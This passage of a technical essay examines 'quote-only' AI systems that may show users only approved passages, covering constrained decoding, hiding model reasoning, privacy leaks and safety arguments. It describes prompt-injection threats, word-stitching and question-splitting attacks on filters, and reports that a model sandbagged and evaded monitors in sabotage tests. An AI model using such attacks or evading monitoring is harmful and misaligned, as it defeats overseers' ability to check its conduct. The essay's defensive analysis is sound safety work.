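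Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and without a constraint its output was correct about 90% of the time. When they allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and any string that started with 0 had to be 00000, which the model would almost never have generated without the constraint.

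To correct this, the program would have to multiply the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model, continuing without restrictions after that token, would finish an allowed text. In the leaflet example, that chance is 0.05 after "Adults" and 0.5 after "People". Step-by-step blocking in effect sets it to 1 for every allowed token. Finding the true value usually takes too much computation, because the model could continue in too many ways.

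Park and colleagues estimate it from earlier attempts. Their algorithm, ASAp, generates a text under the constraint, records how much probability the program blocked, and uses this to correct the next attempt. Suppose the first attempt for the woman is S1. This gives the algorithm the chance after "Adults", 0.05, but it still uses 1 for the chance after "People", so S2 has a 93% chance on the second attempt. Once the algorithm has tried both, S2 has the correct chance of 87%.

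The first attempt is no better than ordinary constrained decoding, and two attempts are enough here only because there are two sentences to choose from. Park and colleagues ran 2,000 attempts on each of 36 programming and sentence-parsing problems with Mistral-7B, and on some problems the estimates had barely improved by the end. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct answers and ordinary constrained decoding produced 12, but on another, ASAp produced 69 and ordinary constrained decoding produced 363. Overall, ASAp had no strong effect on the tasks. A system that has to answer a new question within seconds cannot make thousands of attempts.

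Another remedy is to let the model write freely and discard everything that isn't an allowed passage. This method, rejection sampling, gives each passage exactly the right probability. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), the expected time for one accepted text is proportional to 1 ÷ G, where G is the probability that the model writes an allowed text without constraints. In the leaflet example G is 0.23, so the program would need about four attempts. A model that usually paraphrases might produce a verbatim sentence once in a million attempts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of failed attempts by storing each failed beginning in a trie and removing its probability from later attempts, so that the model never repeats it and the passages keep their correct probabilities.

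*From RAG to RICHES* (2024) combines an FM-index with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the highest-ranked. A search that keeps two texts would start both S1 and S2, and S1 would soon become improbable. This works only if the program ranks the texts by the model's original probabilities, because S1 still ranks higher under the rescaled ones. In a large corpus, the search may also discard the right passage before reaching the words that would raise its rank.

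If the selector outputs pointers, the developer can avoid most of the distortion by constraining the pointers instead. The allowed outputs are then "S1" to "S5" and "none". If each is a single token, the model chooses in one step, so later wording cannot distort the choice. Pointers of several tokens can still cause distortion, because a model that starts a number it isn't allowed to finish must complete a different, valid one.

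### Comparing every span in a text

When the text is short enough, a program can compute the probability of every possible quotation and choose the most probable one. *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?* (Castel, Ram and colleagues, 2021) introduces an efficient way to do this, called exact-extract.

A text of n tokens has n(n + 1) ÷ 2 spans, so a page of 500 tokens has 125,250. A program can score them all with n runs of the model, rather than one run per span, because all the spans that start at the same token are beginnings of one long span that runs to the end of the text. The program feeds that long span to the model once and reads off, at each position, the probability of the next token and the probability that the answer ends there.

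The program works with logarithms, which turn the multiplication of many small probabilities into addition. Call the tokens T₀, T₁ and so on. For a span that starts at token i, the model's run supplies two numbers for each length k:

- ℓ(i, k) is the log-probability that the next token is Tᵢ₊ₖ, after the k tokens before it.
- e(i, k) is the log-probability that the answer ends after those k tokens.

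The log-probability L(i, j) of the first j tokens then follows step by step:

L(i, 0) = 0

L(i, j) = L(i, j − 1) + ℓ(i, j − 1)

The score of the span is L(i, j) + e(i, j), since the model has to write the tokens and then stop. The program computes this score for every i and j and returns the span with the highest one.

Suppose the question is "How often?" and the passage consists of the three tokens "every six hours", with invented probabilities. The model starts with "every" with probability 0.5, continues with "six" (0.9) and "hours" (0.95), and then stops (0.9), so the whole phrase scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.38. The same run also scores "every" and "every six", both below 0.01 because the model is very unlikely to stop after either. A second run, starting from "six", gives "six hours" a score of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.24, and a third scores "hours". The program returns the highest-scoring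 phrase, "every six hours".

Castel and colleagues tested the method with T5-large, an 800-million-parameter Google model, on eight question-answering datasets. They compared it with unconstrained greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training examples | Average lead of exact-extract, in F1 points |
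|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 |

Exact-extract's lead over greedy decoding shrank because the model learned to copy. On SQuAD, 33% of the greedy answers were exact spans of the text with no training examples, 87% with 16 and 95% with 1,024. Because greedy decoding could give answers that were not in the text, the lead combines the benefit of staying within the text with that of finding the most probable span. It does not show how much exact-extract would gain over step-by-step blocking.

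A small lead in F1 is also weak evidence of exact wording. The researchers examined cases in which greedy decoding from a model trained on 1,024 examples gave a different answer from the reference, while exact-extract matched it. Nearly a third of these greedy answers were correct but did not appear in the text, so a quote-only system would have to reject them. For example, the model wrote "60%" where the text had "sixty percent", and "Queen Elizabeth II" where it had only "the Queen".

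Exact-extract did slightly worse than greedy decoding on two of the datasets, BioASQ and HotpotQA, because of tokenization. T5 divides "(1971)" into "(19", "71" and ")", but it writes the answer "1971" as a single token. Exact-extract can't find that token in the text, so it cannot return the year by itself. This problem affected 2% to 9% of the questions in the six datasets where it occurred. On BioASQ, exact-extract scored 59.0 on the affected questions and 95.6 on the others.

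The most probable span is not always the best answer, because a span's probability shrinks with each added token, which puts long passages at a disadvantage. In medicine, the longer passage may include exceptions that a shorter one omits.

A quote-only system can reduce computation by scoring only passages made of whole sentences. For the leaflet, running the model five times, once from the start of each sentence, would score all 15 passages of one or more consecutive sentences, including S1 and S2 together. But no system could do this across a whole library for every question, so a retrieval program would first have to select a few pages.

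### Tests on current models

Two studies from 2026 constrained current open-weight models to copy from a text in their input. Neither used a large corpus. Both asked the models to mark and label spans of a given kind, such as names or grammatical errors.

In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) had four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters list the spans they found in a text. Without a constraint, the models tended to tidy the text as they copied it. Where the input had "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, Llama-3.3-70B wrote "Saint-Gaudens", which a program could not find in the input. Their method, LogitMatch, lets the model generate freely until it opens a quotation. The first quoted token can then be any token in the input, and each later token must continue the quoted passage as it appears in the input, until the model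 closes the quotation.

Tokenization again caused difficulties because the input may contain "Hello" as one token while the model starts with "Hel". The program therefore has to allow every token that matches the beginning of the remaining text, however the input was divided. A closing quotation mark may also share a token with the comma after it. LogitMatch handles these cases, and all its quotations occurred in the input. But like any search by wording, it cannot distinguish between occurrences of a repeated phrase.

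Štulc and Drchal avoid that ambiguity by having their model copy the entire input and insert tags around the spans it selects, so the program can always track its position in the text. The program compares bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, instead of tokens, so a span can start or end inside a token. For example, the model can select "1971" from "(1971)" without the brackets. The program also allows any angle bracket in the source to be copied as ordinary text, so it isn't confused with a tag.

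Štulc and Drchal tested six models on six datasets. In 255,312 constrained attempts, the copy was incomplete 56 times, or 0.022%. All 56 failures occurred when a model that reasons before answering either never finished reasoning or ran out of tokens. These failures return no spans, so the user of a quote-only system would see an abstention rather than a misquotation. With the same instructions but no constraint, the models copied inexactly in 34.6% of attempts. The constraint did not measurably slow the models down.

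One of the datasets comes close to the task of a quote-only system. It has 1,206 legal questions, each with a passage, and half of the passages do not contain the answer. Štulc and Drchal scored the overlap between the selected text and the correct answer from 0 to 100:

| Model | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low reasoning | 51.8 | 52.9 |
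| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 47.9 | 46.8 |

The constraint helped the smallest model, which copied badly, and made almost no difference to the larger ones. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since the researchers ran no significance tests. All the scores are low because the models often chose the wrong text or too much of it. On this dataset, the selected spans averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 for the correct ones.

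Štulc and Drchal also tried the search method. On the legal questions, the program could not find 22.4% of the model's quotations. Yet on four of the six datasets, the search method was more accurate on average than the constrained method, because the models chose better spans when they did not have to copy the whole text and decide at every word whether to open a tag.

On the legal questions, models that did not reason first also wrote 3.6 times as many tokens when copying the whole input as they did with the search method. Longer texts take more tokens to copy.

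## How is private reasoning kept apart from what the user sees?

Only the model's selection may affect what the user sees. A model can fail to follow an instruction to keep its private reasoning separate from the selection, so an ordinary program has to separate them.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose the woman types "I have kidney disease. Can I take these tablets?" and the system may show at most three passages.

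1. A retrieval program searches the approved corpus. It passes on the passages that match best, each with its number and the version of its document. Here it finds S1 to S5.
2. The model receives the question and the five passages, and reasons in ordinary words until it concludes that she needs both S1 and S2. A program deletes this text or puts it in a store that few people can open.
3. The model writes its selection, ["S1", "S2"], in JSON, a common text format for lists and labelled fields. The rules allow one to three passage numbers or the word "none", and nothing else.
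4. The renderer checks that the selection follows the rules, that the retrieval program supplied these passages for this question, and that the leaflet has not changed since.
5. The renderer copies S1 and S2 from the corpus in the leaflet's order, puts the fixed label "From the leaflet:" above them, and sends them to the screen.

Very little information can pass from step 3 to step 4. If the model can select up to three of twenty retrieved passages, and the renderer ignores their order and rejects repeats, there are 1,351 possible selections. Each selection therefore carries only slightly more information than a three-digit number. The format should not include a comment field, even a short one, because the model could use it to send any sentence.

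The checks cover only the form of the selection, so a real but irrelevant passage such as S3 would still pass. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of "wrong answer, valid schema" outputs, particularly from small models.

If a check fails, the renderer should reject the whole selection. Suppose the model writes ["S1", "S9"] and there is no S9. If the renderer dropped S9 and showed the rest, the woman would see S1 alone, which is the dangerous answer. The system can instead ask the model to try again. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which promotes constrained decoding as the alternative, points out that retries multiply the cost, add seconds or minutes, and may never succeed. After one or two attempts, the system should give up and show a fixed message.

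That message must differ from the one for an abstention. If she reads "The leaflet does not answer this", she could take it to mean that there is no warning for people like her. "The system could not answer, please ask a pharmacist" does not describe what the leaflet contains. Constrained decoding makes these failures rarer but does not eliminate them, since a model can use up its tokens before it finishes reasoning, as happened in Štulc and Drchal's work.

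### Three places for the boundary

The simplest arrangement uses one model and one reply. The model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, then writes its selection, and a program discards everything through the closing tag. But the model generates the closing tag like any other text, so it can leave it out, write it too early, or go on reasoning after it.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often open-weight reasoning models include reasoning in their answers when acting as personal assistants. They searched the answers for phrases that typically open a piece of reasoning, such as "Okay," and "I need to". On average, 5.55% of answers contained some reasoning. The rate was 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1, one of the largest models tested, and 26.4% for s1, the worst. These figures are rough because an ordinary answer can also begin with "Okay". In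 one example, DeepSeek-R1 closed its reasoning and correctly refused to give a user's age for a restaurant booking, but then started reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41.

A program that displayed everything after the tag would have shown the user's age. A quote-only renderer would reject the same text because it is not a valid selection, so the answer would fail without revealing the age. This works only if the renderer requires everything after the tag to be a valid selection. A looser program that scans the text for passage numbers would select all three passages from "S3 is irrelevant, so S1 and S2".

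Developers can also apply constrained decoding only to the part after the reasoning, but then the system needs a signal for where that part begins. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write freely until it produces an opening mark, "<<", and then allows only valid output until the closing mark. The prompt and its examples encourage the model to write the opening mark but don't guarantee that it will. Models also use these marks in the middle of their reasoning, so CRANE lets the model write freely again after each closing mark. A quote-only system built this way would need a rule for deciding which of several selections is the answer.

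In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) start the restricted output when the model produces the token that would normally end its reply. This is safer than relying on the model to produce a special mark. The program also caps the length of the free part in case the model never stops.

A stricter arrangement uses separate runs for reasoning and selecting. A reasoner reads the question and the passages and writes notes. A selector then reads all three and can output only a selection. The developer connects only the selector to the renderer, so a missing tag cannot expose the notes. The selector can be a small model or a second run of the reasoner's model. It may still misread the notes, and the second run costs money. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, estimate that a similar two-run method roughly doubles the number of tokens.

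In the last arrangement, a company such as OpenAI runs the model and withholds the reasoning, so the developer receives only the final reply. Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many commercial interfaces do not return the raw reasoning. The developer does not need to remove the reasoning, but also cannot check how the provider separates it from the reply or keep it for a later investigation. The reply is still model-written text and could repeat some of the reasoning, so it has to pass through the renderer like any other reply.

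Providers often let developers restrict the reply to a format, and this feature needs testing too. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better on maths problems when the interface enforced JSON, but its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points when the interface enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would "proceed to solve" the problem, all of which could still be valid XML.

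### Ordinary leaks

The renderer keeps reasoning out of the displayed answer only. Reasoning can still leak through ordinary features of the surrounding software, whichever arrangement the developer has chosen.

| Leak | How it happens | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | The closing tag is missing, and the program takes the reasoning for the answer. | Display nothing except passages that the renderer has copied. |
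| Streamed output | The program sends each token to the screen as the model writes it, before any check. | Hold everything back until the renderer has checked the whole selection. |
| Error message | The program reports a failed check by printing the text that failed, such as "Invalid selection: She has kidney disease, so…". | Use fixed messages with an error code. |
| Logs | A debugging record copies the reasoning to a place where other staff or an outside company can read it. | Keep the reasoning in a separate store with few readers and a deletion date. |
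| Search queries | The model looks up "kidney disease tablets rash" on the web, and the search company receives the woman's diagnosis. | Search only the approved corpus, on the developer's own machines. |

Most chat systems stream their output so that users have something to read while they wait. A quote-only system cannot stream its reasoning, so users may see a blank screen if the model reasons for a long time. The system can show a fixed notice such as "Searching the leaflet" instead. Once the selection passes the checks, the passages appear immediately because the model does not have to generate them.

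### Private data in the reasoning

Leaks would matter less if models could keep sensitive details out of their reasoning. Green and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They invented 20 users, each with 26 pieces of personal data such as name, age and health conditions, and asked models whether to share each piece in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. In the prompt, they told the models to write placeholders, such as "<age>", in their reasoning instead of the real data.

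Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained at least one real item of private data. The researchers read 100 reasoning texts with leaks to find out why. In about three quarters, the model had simply recalled the data. For example, a model considering whether to share the user's age began by writing the age down.

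When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, private data appeared in the hidden reasoning 12 percentage points more often, though the models protected it about 10 points better in their answers. A developer who checks only the answers would miss the increase in the reasoning.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports the same pattern for confidential records about other people. In four families of models with a thinking mode, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the final answer. With Qwen3 8B, thinking reduced leaks in the final answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked information in the reasoning, the answer or both. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. Most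 of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searches for a record's original wording would miss the translations.

An attacker can also ask for the reasoning directly. Green and colleagues ended the prompt with an instruction to repeat anything in the model's input that began with a typical reasoning phrase. On average, in 24.7% of cases this revealed at least one item that a similar attack on the prompt had not. The attack would produce no readable reasoning from a quote-only system, because the renderer cannot display it, but logs and search queries would still be exposed.

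Removing private data from the reasoning before the model answers makes the answers worse. Green and colleagues used a second model to replace private items in the reasoning with placeholders. The models then withheld private data 3 percentage points more often but shared data they were supposed to share 8 points less often. The woman's case suggests why a quote-only system should be careful with this method. Her kidney disease is private, and it is also the reason she needs S2. A filter that removes it from the reasoning could lead the model to choose S1 alone, so it is safer to restrict who can read the reasoning.

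### Does reasoning first protect the model's accuracy?

The selection format gives the model no space to reason. If "S2" is a single token, the model must choose it in one step, so any useful reasoning must come earlier.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models solved fewer reasoning problems when they had to answer in a strict format such as JSON. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 38 percentage points lower on this task in JSON than in plain text, although a program could read nearly all of its JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did worse on the task in OpenAI's JSON mode, partly because it always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

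Critics replied that the comparison was unfair. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt works for .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software. He found that, with better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with the constraint than without it on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the last-letters task.

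In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo confirmed this for Llama 3 8B but not for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On a task that involved tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini got 95% right in free text and 90% under a strict JSON format. When Castillo added three worked examples to the prompt, the scores fell to 93% and 66%. Better prompts had removed much of the loss that Tam and colleagues reported, but not all of it.

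Banerjee and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to let the model reason first. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a system that allows only a finite set of short answers also limits the computation behind each answer. They prove that no such system can decide, for networks of every size, whether a path of one-way links leads from one point to another, unless a widely held belief in the theory of computation is false. A lawyer faces a similar problem when she checks whether one clause depends on another through a chain of references. Free reasoning removes the limit because each extra token adds computation. The proof concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't imply that a model will fail on a five-sentence leaflet.

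In the CRANE paper's experiments, CRANE had the highest accuracy for all nine models on a set of maths word problems. It beat constrained decoding without reasoning by 3 to 18 percentage points, and free reasoning with unconstrained answers by 2 to 10 points.

Lee and colleagues then separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models and problems in maths, science and logic, a request for the format cost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy on average, and constrained decoding cost a further 1.6. They tested two remedies on 72 combinations of model, task and format:

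| Remedy | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Answer freely, then reformat in a second run | 42 | 2 |
| Reason in hidden text, then answer in the format | 43 | 11 |

Even without these remedies, three recent commercial models performed as well or nearly as well when asked to use a specific format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also cites an analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The effect Tam and colleagues described therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

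Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that a well-chosen constraint improves answers. They had six models reason freely about the last-letter puzzle and then used a second run to extract the answer. Requiring exactly four letters in that second run raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points, with the same reasoning in both conditions. They also prove that blocking tokens cannot make the correct answer less likely if the reasoning stays the same and the format allows that answer:

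chance with the constraint = chance without it ÷ allowed share along the correct answer

The allowed share is the same quantity as in the AdapTrack formula, and it is never more than 1.

The proof is less reassuring for the woman with kidney disease than it sounds, because it treats all wrong answers as equally bad. In the earlier example of step-by-step blocking, the constraint raised the chance of S2 from 20% to 40%, consistent with the proof, but it also raised the chance of S1 from 3% to 60%. Without the constraint, most outputs would have been in the model's own words, and a renderer would have rejected them. The constraint turned most of these rejected outputs into dangerous answers.

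Free reasoning should reduce this problem. Once the model has written "she needs both S1 and S2", it will likely assign nearly all the probability to that selection, leaving little for the constraint to block. If the reasoning is mistaken, though, the model will assign just as high a probability to the wrong passage.

None of these experiments asked a model to choose quotations. Tam and colleagues came closest with tasks in which the model picked from a list, such as choosing one of 49 diseases for a patient. On these tasks, the restriction usually did no harm and sometimes helped. Lee and colleagues also expect smaller losses on simple extraction than on the hard problems they used. Selecting passages resembles both the list tasks and the hard problems, because the model picks from a list but may have to reason about exceptions first. Reasoning may also make a model less likely to abstain,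 as it did with most of the Qwen models that Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested.

### Should users see the reasoning?

The case for hiding the reasoning is that nobody has approved it. The model may write "half a tablet is probably safe" and correct itself two sentences later, but a user who reads the first sentence has received the kind of advice the developer built the system to prevent. The reasoning may also contain private data, or claims from the model's training that the approved documents do not support.

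When the reasoning is hidden, the woman cannot tell why the model showed her S1 and S2. It may have taken her kidney disease into account, or it may have misread the question and picked the right passages by luck. If it had misread "kidney" as "liver" and abstained, she would have seen only the fixed message, though the reasoning would have made the mistake obvious.

The renderer can restore some of this without showing any text written by the model. It can link each passage to its place in the leaflet and list the passages that the retrieval program found but the model did not select. A careful reader could then notice that the model left out something relevant, though she still would not know why.

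Auditors, such as a hospital's safety staff, have a stronger claim to see the reasoning than users do. To investigate a bad answer, they need the question, the retrieved passages, the reasoning, the selection and the version of the corpus. A developer who runs an open-weight model can store all of this, but one who relies on a provider's hidden reasoning may have no reasoning to store. The record is also sensitive because it shows that a particular woman has kidney disease. Restricting access and deleting records after a fixed period reduce the privacy risk, but deletion makes old errors harder to investigate.

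Even a complete record of a model's reasoning may not show why it chose a passage. When Green and colleagues replaced private data in the reasoning with placeholders, the answers of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. A further experiment showed that these two models took the data from the prompt and ignored the version in their reasoning, so the reasoning was not a full account of how they reached their answers.

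A model may also write less about the things an auditor is looking for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

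OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and most of the worrying results come from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Across all of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The findings don't concern the choice of quotations, but they do mean that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model chose its quotations honestly. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

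The reasoning may become even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can repeat part of its computation before producing a token, so less of its reasoning is written out in words. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

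Auditors of a quote-only system can also test its choices without reading any reasoning. They can ask the woman's question several times with the words "I have kidney disease" and several times without them, then compare the selections. If the system shows S1 and S2 as often without those words as with them, her condition probably did not affect the choice, even if the model mentioned it in its reasoning every time. The comparison is easy to automate because it involves only short lists of passage numbers.

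## Which harmful outputs does the restriction prevent?

A user can type instructions that make a language model ignore the developer's rules, and a document can contain text that does the same. Such attacks are known as prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider it unlikely that general-purpose systems built on current models can reliably resist them. The safety argument for a quote-only system therefore assumes that an attacker may control the selector completely. It has four premises:

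1. Every approved passage is harmless to show.
2. The system shows only approved passages.
3. Selecting passages and putting them together adds no harm.
4. The system has no other way to affect the world.

If all four are true, the system is safe however badly the model behaves. Premise 2 already does a good deal by itself, because it keeps the model's own words off the screen:

| Harmful output | A manipulated model that writes freely | A manipulated quote-only system |
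|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Can write them from what it learned in training | Can show only instructions that are in the corpus |
| Insults | Can write new ones | Can show one only if an approved document contains it |
| Promises | Can invent a discount | Can show a real offer to a customer who does not qualify |
| Private data | Can repeat anything in its input | Can show only data in the corpus |

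A chatbot that invents promises can cost its operator money. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) cites a report that Air Canada had to compensate a customer for misleading information from its chatbot. A quote-only chatbot could not have made up a refund rule, though it could have quoted the rule for the wrong kind of ticket.

The restriction also removes most of the reason to hijack a company's chatbot, that is, to use it for unrelated work at the company's expense. A user who asks the leaflet system for an essay gets at most a few sentences about tablets. The model's hidden reasoning still costs money, so the developer should cap its length.

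### Checking membership instead of judging meaning

Many chat systems use a second model to judge whether an answer is harmful before the user sees it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this semantic censorship, because it depends on what the text means. Syntactic censorship looks only at the text itself, for example whether it contains a banned word or belongs to a fixed list. They describe both kinds with the same function, where P is the set of permitted texts:

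f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise some fixed text x′ from P

A renderer computes this function. For a quote-only system, P contains every answer made of approved passages, and x′ is the fixed error message.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues give two reasons why meaning cannot be judged reliably. One concerns answers that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a permitted way, so no filter can recognise all malicious software. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

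Their other reason applies to ordinary text of limited length. A user can ask the model to answer in a code that only the user can read, and the encoded answer is as harmful as the plain one. Any innocent-looking text might be a harmful text in some code, so a filter without the code must block everything or allow everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code it is given, but real models make mistakes.

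Checking only whether a text is in the corpus avoids both difficulties. The renderer doesn't have to interpret the text, and it rejects encoded answers because they aren't in the corpus. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues propose a similar system that uses a small set of templates written and vetted by people in advance. They accept that such a system rejects many safe texts. The leaflet system, for example, would reject "No, not until you have asked a doctor", which is the best answer the woman with kidney disease could get.

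### How many answers the system can give

One bit of information is enough to choose between two possible answers, and each further bit doubles the number of answers. A choice among N answers therefore carries log₂ N bits. For a corpus of 10,000 sentences and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the numbers are:

| What the model may choose | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 10,000 | 13.3 |
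| Five different sentences, shown in corpus order | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 59.5 |
| Five sentences in any order | about 10²⁰ | 66.4 |
| 200 free tokens | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 3,300 |

The last figure is an upper limit, since most sequences of 200 tokens are gibberish that a model would hardly ever write.

One person could test premise 1 by reading all 10,000 sentences, which would take 28 hours at ten seconds each. The sentences form about 50 million pairs, and reading those at ten seconds a pair would take 16 years without a break. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues likewise warn that verifying every combination of permitted texts could require unreasonable resources. For any corpus longer than a few pages, premise 3 therefore has to rest on rules about how passages may be combined and on tests of a sample.

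### Is every approved passage harmless?

Whether a passage is harmless depends on the reader and the question. S1 is good advice for most adults but bad advice for the woman with kidney disease. A corpus in which every sentence was a safe answer to every question from every reader would contain very little worth asking about. An approver can realistically confirm only that the organisation is willing to publish each passage.

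The restriction still allows some harmful outputs, though it takes imagination to find examples. A company's harassment policy may quote an insult that staff must not use. A user who asks "What do you think of your customers?" could manipulate the model into answering with that insult. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "screenshot attack", in which a user provokes a chatbot into saying something embarrassing and publishes a picture of it. Explaining that the words came from its own policy would not help the company much.

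Very short passages are a particular risk because the user's question is usually on the screen too. If a page of frequently asked questions contains "Yes." as a separate passage, the system can give that answer to any question, including "Will you give me a full refund?" The approver should merge such an answer with its original question so that the system can only display the two together.

Some passages are safe to show to one user but not to another. A patient may read her own clinical notes, but nobody else's. So before the model receives anything, an ordinary program has to remove the documents that the user may not see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the same rule for a booking assistant, which should have no more access to calendars than the person using it.

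### Why quotations need a minimum length

If single words count as quotations, premise 2 protects nobody. All the words of this sentence occur in the leaflet:

"People with kidney disease may take a few tablets at once."

The pieces come from S2, S1, S4, S5 and S4 again. Each is an exact quotation except for capitalization. A larger corpus contains nearly every common word, so a manipulated model could assemble almost any sentence from it.

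Cherubin and Paverd consider an attack of this kind on their own system, which passes quotations to a second model. In their example, a company's reimbursement guidelines mention completed claims marked as "won", a $10 adjustment and a voucher code. An attacker could ask the model to highlight only the words that spell out "You won a $10 voucher". To prevent this, they require every highlighted passage to be an unbroken run of at least a set number of words, and they don't allow passages to overlap. With a minimum of five words, nobody can assemble the voucher sentence from that document.

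Cherubin and Paverd tested several highlighting methods on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented documents. When passages had to be at least ten words long, even the worst-affected method kept about 99% of them.

However, a five-word minimum is not enough for the leaflet. S2 contains "People with kidney disease must" (five words), and S1 contains "take one tablet every six hours" (six). A system could join them into an instruction for the woman to do what the leaflet forbids. A ten-word minimum would prevent this, but it would also prevent the system from quoting S1, which has only eight words. Requiring whole sentences, however short, is safer than setting a minimum word count, provided an approver has first dealt with sentences like "Yes."

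Whole sentences can still mislead when combined. If the renderer let the model choose the order, the model could put S4 directly before S2: "A few develop a severe rash and must stop at once." "People with kidney disease must not do so without asking a doctor." A woman with kidney disease and a severe rash would read this as an instruction to keep taking the tablets until she has asked a doctor. Keeping the leaflet's order prevents that reading, but it doesn't help when a sentence misleads because the system left out the one before it.

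### Harmless answers that are harmful together

A user can also combine unobjectionable answers into a harmful one. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), an attacking model breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, sends them to a second model and pieces the answers together. No single answer has to be objectionable, so a filter that checks answers one at a time would catch little.

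To measure the harm, Glukhov, Han and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They recorded how much probability the attacker's model gave to the correct option before and after the exchange:

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) ÷ p(before))

The ratio is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, but only the second leaves the attacker nearly certain. Multiplying the ratio by the final probability corrects for this.

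The paper compared this attack with PAIR, an established method that keeps rewording a prompt until the target model complies. A safety filter checked both the questions and the answers.

| Attacker's model | Subject | Leakage from splitting the question | Leakage from PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
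| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Three of the four differences were statistically significant; the difference for Mistral on chemistry was not. The filter also raised fewer alarms when the attacker split the question. It averaged at most 0.34 alarms per attack, even though an attack typically involved six exchanges.

The target model in this experiment answered freely from its training. A quote-only system exposes much less to an attacker, because every answer comes from the corpus. The approver can therefore test the corpus by asking whether it would be safe to give all of it to a hostile reader. If it would, that reader gains no forbidden knowledge by collecting passages one at a time. If the corpus is confidential, approving each passage separately is not enough, since two paragraphs that are harmless on their own may together reveal a merger or a patient's identity.

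When the answer to that test is no, limiting the damage also makes the system less useful. Glukhov, Han and colleagues analyse a defence that sometimes returns an empty answer at random. To cut the expected leakage from each answer to a tenth, the system must answer only one question in ten, including those from honest users. They also prove a more general limit for any defence that bounds leakage, which arises because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap.

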